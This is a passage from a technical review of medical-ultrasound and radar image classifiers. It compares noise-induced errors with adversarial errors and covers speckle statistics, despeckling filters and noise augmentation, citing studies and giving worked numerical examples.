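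The actual boundary is a sphere because the average intensity depends only on the total squared amplitude. Its radius is 4.71, and the median dark patch is 3.96 from the centre, so the patch is 0.75 from the boundary. This is consistent with the theorem, but using the half-space formula as an exact prediction would have overstated the distance by more than a third. The median patch would cross the boundary if every echo in it were 19% stronger.

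Ford and colleagues also assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. A biopsy result does not depend on speckle, but speckle can hide the evidence for it in the image. Even with the best possible rule for telling the two patches apart, an image just beyond the boundary looks more like a bright patch than a dark one, whichever patch it came from.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary test errors with adversarial ones in an artificial visual task whose true class boundary they knew. When they approximated training on unlimited data, the ordinary errors tended to lie near the true boundary, where people would also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Their number fell by 90% when the attacker could use only images that the task could produce, and most of the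 remaining ones were also near the true boundary. The finding weakens the claim that random variation and adversarial search lead to the same errors, because a search can reach images that natural variation would almost never produce.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can move in any direction, which is realistic for a stored image but not for a field with a tank in it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated what happens when an attacker is limited to $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. If the boundary curves little, the nearest error is then about

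$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

times as far away as it would be for an unrestricted attacker. In a 128 by 128 image, an attacker with 164 directions, or 1% of the total, has to go 10 times as far. With 16 directions the factor is 32, which moves the nearest error from 0.23 to 7.4, more than half the length of the random noise.

By this calculation, an attacker who controls only a few objects on the ground can do little better than a random change of the same size. The reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues simulated still worked, partly because reflectors are so bright that they can change the image by a large amount. The search could also choose where to place each reflector, so the changes were not in random directions.

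### Smooth noise leaves fine detail untested

Speckle comes in grains, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together. One can adapt the half-space formula to such noise by writing its covariance as a matrix $\Sigma$, whose entries state how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Along the direction $v$, the noise then has the standard deviation

$$\sigma_v = \sqrt{v^{\mathsf T} \Sigma\, v},$$

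and the same argument as before gives $b = -\sigma_v\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The distance to the error now depends on the direction in which it lies. To get a formula that works for every direction, one has to measure a change $\delta$ in units of the noise,

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T} \Sigma^{-1} \delta},$$

which counts a change as large if the noise rarely produces it. In these units the nearest error is at a distance of $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, or 2.33 for an error rate of 1%. In ordinary pixel values it could be almost anywhere.

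Suppose somebody smooths independent noise with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 2 pixels, then rescales the result so that each pixel varies by 0.1 as before. The noise is now strong in broad patterns and very weak in fine ones:

| Pattern that leads to the error | Noise along that pattern, $\sigma_v$ | Distance at 1% error | Distance at one error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, with independent noise | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
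| Broad change of brightness, with smooth noise | 0.71 | 1.65 | 3.4 |
| Stripes repeating every 8 pixels, with smooth noise | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Stripes repeating every 4 pixels, with smooth noise | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

An error rate of one in a million under smooth noise therefore does not rule out an error at a distance of 0.024, a tenth of the distance that corresponded to a 1% error rate under independent noise. Smooth noise contains almost no fine stripes, so testing with it can't show how the classifier would respond to them. US-JEPA lost only 0.6% of its score on one task under severe speckle, but it was tested on smoothed speckle of this general kind. That result is encouraging for natural speckle but is not evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who edits fine detail in the file.

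Ordinary networks also tend to be sensitive to changes in fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern at a time to photographs, each at the same total strength. A network with ordinary training was very sensitive to all but the broadest patterns. Attacks on such networks also contained more fine detail than attacks on networks trained to resist them. Tests with smooth noise therefore mostly use the patterns that ordinary networks handle best.

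A disturbance can match the grain of real speckle and still be unrealistic. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as artificial fog at every spatial frequency. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a network that had never seen the noise. A covariance matrix records only how strongly pairs of pixels vary together, so it misses other structure such as the soft shapes of fog or the small dark holes of compressed speckle.

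### The worst of many speckle patterns

Someone who keeps the worst of many speckle patterns gains more with every pattern tried. If each independent pattern has a 0.5% chance of causing an error, the odds are:

| Patterns tried | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats average-case and worst-case robustness as the two ends of a spectrum. Testing a classifier on the worst of $k$ random noise patterns falls between them, and a larger $k$ moves the test closer to the worst case. Even 500 patterns are a weak search for the worst case. If the decision boundary is flat and the noise is independent in each pixel, the worst of 500 patterns moves a 128 by 128 image about three standard deviations towards the boundary on average. An attacker who knew the direction of the boundary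 could move the image 128 standard deviations towards it with a change of the same total length.

Dietrich and McShannon's thyroid attack produced adversarial errors because it used the network's outputs to choose the speckle. A sonographer who saves the sharpest of ten images also makes a selection, but without regard to the classifier, so an error on the saved image is noise-induced.

Software can make such a selection without anyone intending it. A program might examine 500 frames of an ultrasound recording and raise an alarm if any frame looks malignant. If the frames were independent and each had a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the program would raise a false alarm for 92% of healthy patients. These errors are noise-induced, because the classifier is the whole program, including the rule for combining frames, and nobody chose the recording to mislead it. The real rate would be lower because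 successive frames share much of their speckle, but the designer should still measure errors per recording rather than per frame.

### An operator who looks for the wanted answer

A doctor who believes that a lump is benign might adjust the scanner until the classifier labels it benign. The doctor isn't trying to make the classifier fail and may well be right about the lump. But stopping only at a benign result makes that result more likely, which can correct an error if the lump is benign or cause one if it is malignant.

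In an invented example, a classifier recognises 90% of malignant lumps and 80% of benign ones at any single setting. The operator tries up to five settings and stops at the first "benign" result. If errors at different settings were independent, a malignant lump would be labelled malignant at all five settings only 59% of the time ($0.9^5 = 0.59$), while nearly every benign lump would get the correct label. Among 30 malignant and 70 benign lumps, accuracy would rise from 83% to 88%, but the number of missed cancers would rise from 3 to about 12.

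The effect would be smaller with real settings applied to one scan, which are far from independent because the speckle and the anatomy stay the same. Byra and colleagues nonetheless showed how much the display setting can matter when someone chooses it after seeing the classifier's answer. An investigator should be able to treat the missed cancers in the example as adversarial errors, because they depend on a search through the classifier's answers and tests at settings chosen in advance would underestimate them. The usual definition does not quite cover them, because it requires an intention to make the classifier fail. A more useful test is whether anyone selected the input after seeing the output.

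### One black pixel

Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025), in *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, compared two single-pixel changes to BUSI images, using a ResNet-50 classifier. One was the adversarial one-pixel attack. The other, which they describe as device-related noise, set the pixel to black. The attack turned 17 correct answers into wrong ones, and the black pixel did so for 29.

It seems odd that a random fault should do more damage than an attack that searches for the most damaging pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced such an attack. It uses differential evolution, a procedure that repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The attack could change the label of 68% of the images in one version of CIFAR-10 and 16% of those in ImageNet.

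The explanation is probably the number of positions the blackout test covered. Huang and colleagues describe image regions where individual blackouts changed the network's answer and reduced its uncertainty. Mapping such regions requires trying many positions, one at a time. If a single harmful position was enough for an image to count among the 29, the blackout test was also a search, perhaps a more thorough one than the attack.

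The counts support this reading. An attacker who can set any pixel to any value can make it black, so a perfect one-pixel attack on the same images would have changed at least 29 answers. The actual attack changed only 17, so it must have missed some. One randomly placed black pixel per image seems unlikely to have done better than even an imperfect search.

The share of images with a weak position can be far larger than the chance that a random fault hits one. *Algorithmic Probability-Guided Machine Learning on Non-Differentiable Spaces* counted weak positions in small computer-generated patterns and found an average of 139 per image, or 13.56% of the pixels, for one neural network. A randomly placed fault would cause an error at about that rate, while an exhaustive search would succeed on every image with at least one weak position. Weak positions also tend to occur in patches because neighbouring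 pixels feed into the same parts of a convolutional network, as the review *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* explains.

One can measure the effect of a dead pixel as noise by choosing many positions without consulting the classifier, blacking out each one in every test image, and averaging the error counts. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) illustrates how easily such a test becomes an attack. It picks a pixel at random and calls it "critical" if changing it causes an error. A single attempt tests the effect of a random change, but repeating it until a critical pixel turns up is a deliberate search for an error.

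A dead pixel is also an unlikely fault for an ultrasound scanner. Beamforming computes each pixel from the signals of many transducer elements, so if one of 64 equally weighted elements fails, every pixel that used it loses a sixty-fourth of its sum, rather than one pixel turning black. A single black pixel could come from a damaged file or from software that processes the image later.

Huang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. On average, uncertainty rose after both the attack and the blackout, so it did not distinguish between them. The network had been more uncertain about the images that failed even before they were changed. High uncertainty is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show what caused an error.

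### Investigating a single wrong answer

An investigator can first run the stored file through the software again. If the answer changes, some of the variation comes from the software or from a manual step such as marking the lesion. Commercial systems need this check too. Yongping, Zhou and Wang examined the repeatability of a program that classifies breast lesions in *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*.

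The next step is to repeat the scan with the same probe and settings, moving the probe as little as possible. The new image will have new sensor noise but nearly the same speckle. If the error disappears, sensor noise is a plausible cause, though a slight movement could also have changed the speckle. If the error persists, the investigator can shift the probe a little to get a different speckle pattern. An error that remains after this probably has a more stable cause, such as a misplaced threshold, the classifier's reliance on the background, a shadow or, in radar, a reflector that somebody has placed on the ground.

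Repeating the scan cannot rule out tampering with the original file, because the new image would contain neither an altered pixel nor the original chance pattern. A few correct repeats are also weak evidence of a low error rate. Ten correct answers in a row would still occur about 5% of the time if the true error rate were 26%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 repeats, all correct. The original error should not count as a trial, since it prompted the investigation.

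Varying the gain, depth, frequency and compression shows how much the classifier's answer depends on them. It is best to do this on the scanner, because added noise leaves out effects such as probe pressure, as *Image Noise Reveals Weaknesses in Breast Ultrasound AI* points out. If the answer is wrong over a wide range of settings, nobody needed to search for a setting that caused the error. If it is wrong only at the recorded setting, somebody may have picked that setting for its result, but it could also be chance. If one setting in 20 gives a wrong answer, an operator who chooses at random will pick it 5% of the time. A log of the settings the operator tried and the answers they produced would be much stronger evidence.

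An investigator who has the raw data can rebuild the image and compare it with the stored one. If they match, nobody altered the file after the image was formed, although someone could still have placed a reflector or a false signal in the scene. If they differ, ordinary processing may be the cause. Ford and colleagues tested a network on photographs with severe Gaussian noise and got 57% accuracy when they added the noise directly, but 10% on the published copies, which had been JPEG-compressed. The two versions were hard to tell apart by eye, and no attacker was involved. An investigator should therefore apply the usual compression and filtering to the rebuilt image before suspecting tampering.

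An unexplained difference can be compared with, for example, 1,000 random disturbances that have the same total strength and balance of broad and fine patterns. If the real difference causes the error and none of the random ones do, it is unusually well aligned with the classifier's weakness. That suggests it was chosen deliberately, but a systematic processing fault could have the same effect.

Checking whether the image lies close to the decision boundary is less useful for telling the two errors apart. In the half-space example, an image that noise pushes across the boundary ends up only about 0.034 beyond it on average, and an attacker who makes the smallest possible change also stops just beyond it.

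Comparing error rates across sites can reveal causes that no single image shows. Errors from sensor noise should be more common where lesions lie deeper or scanners produce weaker signals, and they should decrease after a change that improves the signal. A cluster of false alarms at one clinic that earns money from the resulting procedures would justify investigation. But classifier performance varied widely across the breast image collections that Wang compared, without any attack, so a high error rate at one site is not evidence of wrongdoing. Small sites may also have too few cases for a useful comparison. An investigator needs about 435 benign cases from each site to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% at the 5% significance level.

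The most direct evidence of an adversarial error is a record of the attacker's search for an image that the classifier would get wrong. An attack that tries hundreds of versions of one scan leaves hundreds of nearly identical submissions in the classifier's log, if the hospital or software company keeps one. The absence of such a record is weaker evidence that no attack took place, because the attacker could have run the search on a copy of the network or on a surrogate model.

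## Removing speckle and training with added noise

Developers try to prevent noise-induced errors in two main ways. Despeckling reduces the speckle in an image before classification. Augmentation randomly changes the training images, for example by adding noise, so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes. Both can raise accuracy, but they can also remove detail needed for diagnosis or cause more cancers to be missed.

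### A filter that uses local statistics

Replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbours reduces speckle but blurs edges and dims small bright objects. *Speckle Reduction with Adaptive Stack Filters* (2013) describes the Lee and Frost filters as widely used for SAR. The Lee filter averages strongly only where the image seems uniform. It does not need a clean reference image because the strength of the speckle is known from theory. With $L$ looks, the variance of the intensity in a uniform area is $1/L$ times the square of the mean.

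For a pixel of intensity $I$, the filter measures the mean $m$ and the variance $v$ in a surrounding window, for example 7 by 7 pixels. If $v/m^2$ is close to $1/L$, speckle alone can explain the variation, and any excess probably comes from the scene. In its simplest form, the filter estimates the true mean intensity as

$$\hat{\mu} = m + k\,(I - m), \qquad k = 1 - \frac{1/L}{v/m^2},$$

and sets $k$ to zero if it comes out negative. On uniform ground $k$ is near 0, so the output is the window's average. If an edge makes $v/m^2$ four times as large as $1/L$, then $k$ is 0.75 and the pixel keeps most of its own value.

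The filter cannot distinguish a small object from a peak in the speckle. Suppose single-look ground has a mean intensity of 1 and one pixel in the window has an intensity of 10. On average, $v/m^2$ is then about 1.86, so $k$ is 0.46 and the filter lowers the pixel to about 5.2. It would lower a pixel of intensity 5 to about 1.5, making it almost invisible. This is usually right, because about one pixel in 150 on plain ground exceeds 5 through speckle alone, but the same rule would also erase a faint corner of a vehicle.

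The filter leaves some speckle behind as well. In uniform single-look speckle, $v/m^2$ measured from 49 independent pixels varies by about 29% from window to window, so some windows seem to contain structure by chance. The variation is larger in real images, where each speckle grain covers several pixels and a window therefore holds fewer independent values.

### A network that never sees a clean image

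A neural network can learn despeckling from pairs of speckled and clean images, but nobody can take a clean ultrasound image of a patient. Pairs of images with independent speckle are also hard to get, because repeated scans show the same pattern. Li and colleagues designed Speckle2Self to learn from single images instead. It makes three copies of an image, keeps one at full size, and shrinks the other two to a half and a quarter of their width and height before enlarging them again. The broad anatomy is the same in all three copies, but the fine grain differs.

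Each copy goes through its own encoder, a network that condenses it into features, and a shared decoder turns the features back into an image. If $Y_k$ is copy number $k$ and $X_k$ the corresponding output, training minimises

$$\sum_k \lVert X_k - Y_k \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{k \neq l} \lVert X_k - X_l \rVert_1.$$

The first part of the loss penalises squared differences between each output and its own copy, and the second penalises absolute differences between the outputs. The best compromise keeps what the copies share, which is mostly anatomy, and removes the rest, which is mostly speckle. Much of the speckle remained when Li and colleagues used the same kind of difference in both parts, whether squared or absolute.

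The network was trained on 419 images of the carotid artery from five volunteers. It was also trained and tested on simulated scans, for which the clean image is known. On one simulated set, its output had a structural similarity of 0.77 to the clean images, compared with 0.74 for the best conventional filter and 0.94 for a network trained with the clean images.

The method treats detail that changes with scale as speckle, but a thin membrane or a tiny calcium deposit would also change or disappear when the image shrinks to a quarter of its size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their output is slightly blurred along tissue boundaries and may not be ideal for diagnosis. They consider it more promising for measuring and outlining anatomy.

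### Why a smoother picture need not give a better classification

A despeckled image is computed entirely from the speckled one, so it can't contain any new information about the patient or the ground. If $g$ is the despeckling step and $f$ a classifier, then $f(g(x))$ is itself a classifier of the original image $x$, so the best possible classifier of the original is at least as accurate as the best possible classifier of the despeckled version. *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* states that reducing noise significantly benefits every later task that uses SAR images, but this can't be true of classification with the best possible classifier.

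Despeckling can still help a classifier that is not the best possible. A program that classifies the earlier dark and bright patches from single pixels is wrong 37.5% of the time, and averaging 16 independent pixels first would cut this to 8.5%. *Revisiting the effect of spatial resolution on information content* (Palacio, Ferrero and Frery, 2018) may show the same effect in a filtered polarimetric SAR image, which combines several polarisations. Filtering always improved the results of two older kinds of classifier for windows up to at least 7 by 7 pixels. Such classifiers typically label each pixel from its own values, so the filter adds the averaging they lack. A convolutional network can learn to average, so it has less to gain. A despeckling network may still help it by adding knowledge from the other images the despeckling network was trained on, which matters most when labelled images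 are scarce.

Li and colleagues tested two very different programs on 120 carotid images. Flood fill is a simple rule that spreads from a starting point to neighbouring pixels of similar brightness. SAM 2 is a large general-purpose neural network for outlining objects. The scores below are the area shared by the program's outline and the correct one, divided by the area that the two cover together. Homogeneity, which Li and colleagues measured on a separate test set, is higher for smoother images:

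| Despeckling method | Homogeneity | SAM 2 | Flood fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 0.868 | 0.175 |
| Speckle2Self | 0.725 | 0.914 | 0.497 |
| Non-local means | 0.691 | 0.918 | 0.273 |
| OBNLM (non-local means adapted for ultrasound) | 0.460 | 0.811 | 0.028 |
| Noise2Void | 0.215 | 0.835 | 0.170 |
| Neighbor2Neighbor | 0.213 | 0.895 | 0.170 |

Speckle2Self almost tripled flood fill's score but raised SAM 2's by only 0.05. Five of the eleven despeckling methods lowered SAM 2's score. Smoothness also predicted outline quality poorly, since OBNLM produced much smoother images than Neighbor2Neighbor but worse outlines. Some scores may contain copying errors, because two pairs of methods have identical SAM 2 results to three decimal places.

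Classification results for breast ultrasound are mixed too. Onjun and colleagues built a small network that uses wavelets to shrink its internal images, and tested it with and without despeckling of the input. The despeckling step splits the image into coarse structure and fine detail, then shrinks every detail value towards zero by

$$\lambda = \hat{\sigma}\sqrt{2 \ln N},$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the estimated noise and $N$ the number of detail values. For a 224 by 224 image, $\lambda$ is about 4.3 times the noise at the finest level. Any detail weaker than that disappears, including a faint lesion edge.

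The malignant recall in the next table is not in the published results. It follows from the published accuracy and specificity (the recall for benign images) if the test set held equal numbers of benign and malignant images, an assumption that fits the published precision:

| Added speckle | Despeckled | Accuracy | Malignant recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| None | Yes | 93.9% | 92.2% |
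| 10% | No | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| 10% | Yes | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| 20% | No | 89.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 92.2% | 90.5% |

Despeckling lowered accuracy at the middle noise level but seems to have raised malignant recall at all three, so judging it by accuracy alone would be misleading. The differences may be partly due to chance. Without despeckling, the network was more accurate with 10% added speckle than with none, which suggests that results vary by a few points between training runs. Every accuracy in the table also matches a whole number of correct answers out of 902, as expected if the figures come from single runs rather than averages.

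On an independent set of breast images, the method had an AUC of 0.47, no better than guessing. Onjun and colleagues had split their data by image because it had no patient identifiers, so the same lesion could appear in both the training and test sets.

*A transducer adaptive denoising model for medical ultrasound* reports better classification of real breast images than with competing methods, although the model's average gain in structural similarity was only 1.67%. Another option is to train the denoising and classification networks together. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) describes a radar system that combines a despeckling network with a classification network and recognised ten types of target with over 82% accuracy at various speckle levels. Joint training could let the classification penalty influence which details the despeckling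 network keeps.

### Erased and invented detail

Despeckling studies often report the equivalent number of looks, which is the squared mean intensity of a uniform area divided by its variance. For ordinary speckle this equals the number of looks, $L$. The score measures only how smooth the uniform areas are, so a filter that made every field a single shade of grey would have an infinite score even if it erased every vehicle.

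*A Practical Solution for SAR Despeckling With Adversarial Learning Generated Speckled-to-Speckled Images* (2019) measured how well each method preserved edges, average brightness and point targets (small bright objects). SAR-BM3D, an established filter that averages similar patches, preserved brightness and point targets less well than the paper's networks. This is a serious flaw for vehicle recognition, which depends heavily on a few bright points.

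One can check whether a despeckling filter erased detail from a radar image by dividing the original intensity by the filtered intensity. If the filter removed only speckle, the result is featureless grain with a mean of 1. Any outline of a road or vehicle shows that the filter removed part of the scene. For a log-compressed ultrasound image, one subtracts the filtered image from the original instead.

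This check is less reliable for invented detail, which can be faint and look plausible. A despeckling network learns what images usually look like and may add a familiar structure where the data are ambiguous. Li and colleagues marked "imagined details" in a comparison of despeckled images from two scanners that had supplied no training data. After about 30 minutes of further training on each scanner's images, the network preserved the real structures better.

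The risk is greater when a network turns a radar image into something like a photograph. Lee, Do and Kim (2026) present a fast method for this in *SPACE-SET* and suggest that such images could be used with software made for optical images. Radar does not measure colour, so the network has to infer it from the pairs of radar and optical images used in training, and it may infer some roof details the same way. A classifier given only the translated image cannot distinguish measured details from inferred ones, so giving it the original image as well is safer.

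### Simulating speckle before compression

Augmentation leaves the test image alone and changes the training images instead. To teach a network about real speckle, the simulated speckle has to arise in the same order as in the instrument:

1. Start from an estimate of the true mean intensity $\mu$ at every point, such as a despeckled image with its logarithmic compression undone.
2. At every point, draw a random complex number $w$ whose real and imaginary parts are independent normal variables with variance ½, and multiply it by $\sqrt{\mu}$.
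3. Blur the complex values with the instrument's point spread function $h$, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. This gives the speckle a realistic grain.
4. Add complex sensor noise $n$ at a realistic level, which for ultrasound usually means more noise at greater depth.
5. Take the squared magnitude, repeat from step 2 with new random numbers, and average the $L$ results.
6. Apply the compression, and only then resize the image for the network.

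In one formula, the intensity before compression is

$$I = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left| h * (\sqrt{\mu}\, w_l) + n_l \right|^2,$$

where $*$ stands for the blurring. To check the result, one can simulate a uniform area without sensor noise. Its intensity should have a relative spread of $1/\sqrt{L}$, and its grains should be as large as those in a real image from the same instrument.

A full acoustic simulation is more accurate but much slower. Li and colleagues placed scatterers according to the brightness of a clean picture, simulated a 192-element probe, beamformed the echoes and compressed the result. Each image took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, one computer would need almost five years to create new versions of 1,000 training images for each of 100 passes through the data. The recipe above requires little computation beyond a blur, so it can run during training.

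Starting from a despeckled image matters because the original already has speckle. If someone multiplies an image with $L_0$ looks by new speckle with $L$ looks, the relative variance in a uniform area becomes

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{L_0}\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right) - 1.$$

Multiplying an already speckled image by simulated speckle raises the relative spread of its intensity (standard deviation divided by mean) from 100% to 173% if both patterns are single-look, and from 50% to 75% if both are four-look. Despeckling the image first avoids most of this excess, but any object the filter erases will be missing from every simulated version.

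Many studies use the simpler method of adding independent noise to each pixel of the finished image. A network trained this way can learn to reduce noise in a way that fails on real speckle. For example, averaging blocks of 3 by 3 pixels reduces the spread of independent noise by two thirds, but reduces the spread of real speckle by only about 14% if the point spread function has a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Onjun and colleagues, who used independent noise, acknowledge that it leaves out the grain of speckle, the logarithmic compression and the filters that manufacturers apply.

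### From Kwak's network to despeckled training pairs

Kwak and colleagues followed part of this recipe in *Speckle-Noise-Invariant Convolutional Neural Network for SAR Target Recognition* (2019). They despeckled the MSTAR images with an improved version of a filter by Lee and then added simulated speckle to create the training images. They also penalised the network when speckle changed its features. If $F(x)$ stands for the features of an image $x$, and $x'$ is the same scene with different speckle, a penalty of this kind has the form

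$$\text{classification penalty} + \beta\,\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much stability counts. Ordinary augmentation asks only for the right answer on each noisy image, while this penalty also asks for similar features. If $\beta$ is too large, however, the network can satisfy it by ignoring fine detail altogether.

Kwak and colleagues reported that their network was notably more accurate than conventional methods. But when Zhai and colleagues later ran tests with a different kind of simulated noise, Kwak's network lost the most accuracy. A network that tolerates one kind of simulated noise may still be very sensitive to others.

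More recent systems use similar pairs of images. In SPACE-SET, one network receives the original radar image, a second receives a version with added speckle, and training penalises differences between their features. Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues (2025), in *General Feature Extraction in SAR Target Classification*, used a despeckling network instead of adding noise. A "teacher" network received a despeckled view of each image, while a "student" received speckled views and learned to match the teacher's outputs. This avoids adding speckle to images that already have it.

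Muzeau and colleagues trained the student on 199,040 unlabelled radar images from a French research aircraft. They used its features to classify MSTAR images by comparing them with a few labelled examples. With ten examples per class, accuracy was 95.9%, against 52.2% for a ResNet-34 trained on the same examples. The student's training also used cropping, lower resolution and shifts in brightness. No experiment left out the despeckling, so how much despeckling contributed is unknown. The labelled examples came from MSTAR, so its matching backgrounds may also have raised the accuracy.

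### Fourteen ultrasound tasks

Tupper and Gagné ran the broadest test of augmentation for ultrasound, comparing 14 augmentations on seven classification tasks and seven outlining tasks. They trained each network 30 times with different random seeds, applying one augmentation to half of the images on average. They also found no augmentation in 85 of 165 earlier studies that had used the same datasets.

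For speckle reduction, they applied a bilateral filter of random strength, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness. Their Gaussian noise was independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of up to 38 grey levels out of 255. The score for classification was mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a network ranks the images of each class above the others. The changes are percentages of the score without augmentation:

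| Task | Score without augmentation | Speckle reduction | Gaussian noise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ovarian tumour | 0.533 | +15.4% | +19.2% | +22.0% |
| Type of liver mass | 0.632 | +6.1% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Quality of heart scan | 0.584 | +4.6% | +2.6% | +7.4% |
| Fatty liver | 0.758 | +1.8% | +3.5% | +3.8% |
| Gallbladder cancer | 0.764 | +0.8% | −3.1% | +4.0% |
| Lung disease | 0.864 | +0.8% | −1.1% | −1.1% |
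| Organ or view | 0.981 | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Average | | +4.12% | +3.38% | +5.48% |

The ovarian task accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the average gain is 2.2% for speckle reduction and only 0.7% for Gaussian noise. Rotation helped the ovarian task even more, so the benefit there probably came from more varied training images rather than from learning about noise. Tupper and Gagné tested on ordinary images without added noise, so their results show whether an augmentation improves normal performance, not whether it protects a network when noise increases.

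The effect of Gaussian noise on outlining depended on the target. It improved the outlines of whole livers by 2.8%, but on the same set of images it lowered the Dice score for liver masses from 0.507 to 0.302, a loss of 40.4%. It improved results on the other six outlining tasks by an average of 0.9%.

A few failed training runs cannot explain the loss. The standard error implies that the 30 runs had a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is too small for a mixture of normal results and complete failures. Perhaps the masses differ only slightly from the surrounding liver in brightness and texture, and the noise hides these differences but leaves the edge of the liver visible. Tupper and Gagné did not test this explanation.

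They also tried TrivialAugment, which applies two augmentations picked at random from a fixed list to each image. With all 14 augmentations on the list, it improved results on 11 of the 14 tasks, and classification scores rose by 7.6% on average. Using only the most effective augmentations for each task gave larger gains. But they seem to have ranked the augmentations by the same test scores, which would make the selected lists look somewhat better than they are.

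The liver masses were again the worst case. Their loss was 10.6% with 13 augmentations on the list and 23.3% after the 14th was added, which was Gaussian noise, the most harmful on its own. Because the list also includes the option of no change, each image has only about a 13% chance of receiving the noise, but that was apparently enough to do damage.

Other researchers have designed augmentations specifically for ultrasound. Ramakers (2024), in *UltraAugment*, simulated artefacts and altered speckle patterns, and found that this can improve outlining. Singla, Ringstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Speckle and Shadows*, turned B-mode images into maps of the Nakagami distribution's parameters, but their preliminary results reflect how hard such changes are to design. In Tupper and Gagné's experiments, none of the four augmentations designed for ultrasound consistently beat all the general ones.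 The ranking also changed with the network, so developers have to test augmentations on their own task and model.

### Matched noise and the cancers it misses

Matched-noise training, the most direct preparation for a known type of noise, uses training images with the same type and level of noise as the test images. Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues tried this with their two breast-ultrasound classifiers. Under severe Gaussian noise, the small network's accuracy rose from about 46% to 72%, matching its accuracy on clean images. The largest gain they report, 56.5%, appears to be this rise as a percentage of the original 46%. The other classifier, Inception V3, improved less.

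Malignant recall fell for both networks after matched-noise training. For the small network, part of the fall may be a correction, because training on clean images had left it prone to classify noisy images as malignant. That explanation doesn't fit Inception V3, which had already tended to classify noisy images as benign.

Both falls could have a common cause. When noise weakens the evidence, the most accurate classifier relies more on how common each class is, and BUSI has about twice as many benign images as malignant ones. In an invented example with BUSI's ratio, the scores of benign and malignant images follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Noise reduces the distance between the curves from 2 to 1:

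| Images | Decision threshold | Accuracy | Malignant recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Most accurate | 86% | 74% |
| Noisy | Most accurate | 73% | 41% |
| Noisy | Equal error rates for both classes | 69% | 69% |

On noisy images, the most accurate threshold finds only 41% of the cancers. A threshold four percentage points less accurate would find 69%. Training normally reduces the average penalty over all images, so it does not favor the second threshold unless the developer gives malignant cases more weight or chooses the threshold separately. Neither step recovers the evidence that the noise destroyed, and finding 85% of the cancers would still mean calling about half of the benign images malignant.

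The recovery to 72% may also be less impressive than it seems, because the test images included BUSI's lesion masks, whose outlines remain easy to see under heavy noise. If half of the test images were masks and the network classified 88% of them correctly, it would need to get only 56% of the real scans right to reach 72% overall, which it could do by labelling every scan benign.

Nobody knows how noisy a clinic's next scan will be, so training has to cover a range of noise levels. *An Effective Two-stage Noise Training Methodology for Classification of Breast Ultrasound Images*, by Bian and Somani, describes training with single types of noise and with mixtures. A wider range makes the network less dependent on one noise level but also makes its task harder. Giving the network an estimate of each image's noise level might help, because it could then rely on fine detail only when the noise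 is low enough.

### Should augmentation preserve the structure that carries the label?

Salem and Diab propose as a general rule that augmentation works when it preserves the structure that identifies the class. Their images of laser speckle are a good test because the speckle itself identifies the material. They compared 20 combinations of augmentations on two networks and fitted a linear formula to the macro F1 scores. For EfficientNet-B0, the formula predicts that the score falls by 0.27 for each unit of blur and rises by 0.22 for each unit of noise with a speckle-like grain. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would lower the score by about 0.16. ResNet18 showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

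The harm from blur and independent noise fits the rule, though some of it may come from testing on unaltered images. The benefit of speckle-like noise is less certain. For EfficientNet-B0, simply cropping images at random was also among the best options, so speckle-like noise may have been harmless rather than helpful. A linear fit can make a harmless change look helpful. Scores collapsed at every level of blur, which a straight line cannot follow, so the fit may underestimate the score without augmentation and make any harmless change seem to raise it. Each network has only 20 averaged scores from which to estimate six effects, too few to determine whether speckle-like noise helped.

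The ultrasound results support the rule only in part. It can explain why smoothing speckle was harmless or helpful in most of the tasks that Tupper and Gagné tested, if the labels in those tasks depend mainly on shapes and broad patterns. It can also explain the results for liver masses. Under the rule, noise should harm a network that grades the quality of heart scans, since a good scan with added noise arguably deserves a lower grade. But Gaussian noise raised the score on that task by 2.6%, and artificial haze raised it by 3.5%. The graders may have judged how clearly they could see the heart's walls rather than how grainy the image looked.

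Developers seldom know which structure indicates the label, so the rule is more useful for suggesting experiments than for predicting their results. For example, noise helped to classify liver masses but ruined their outlines, and few people would have predicted both.

### What noise training does against attacks

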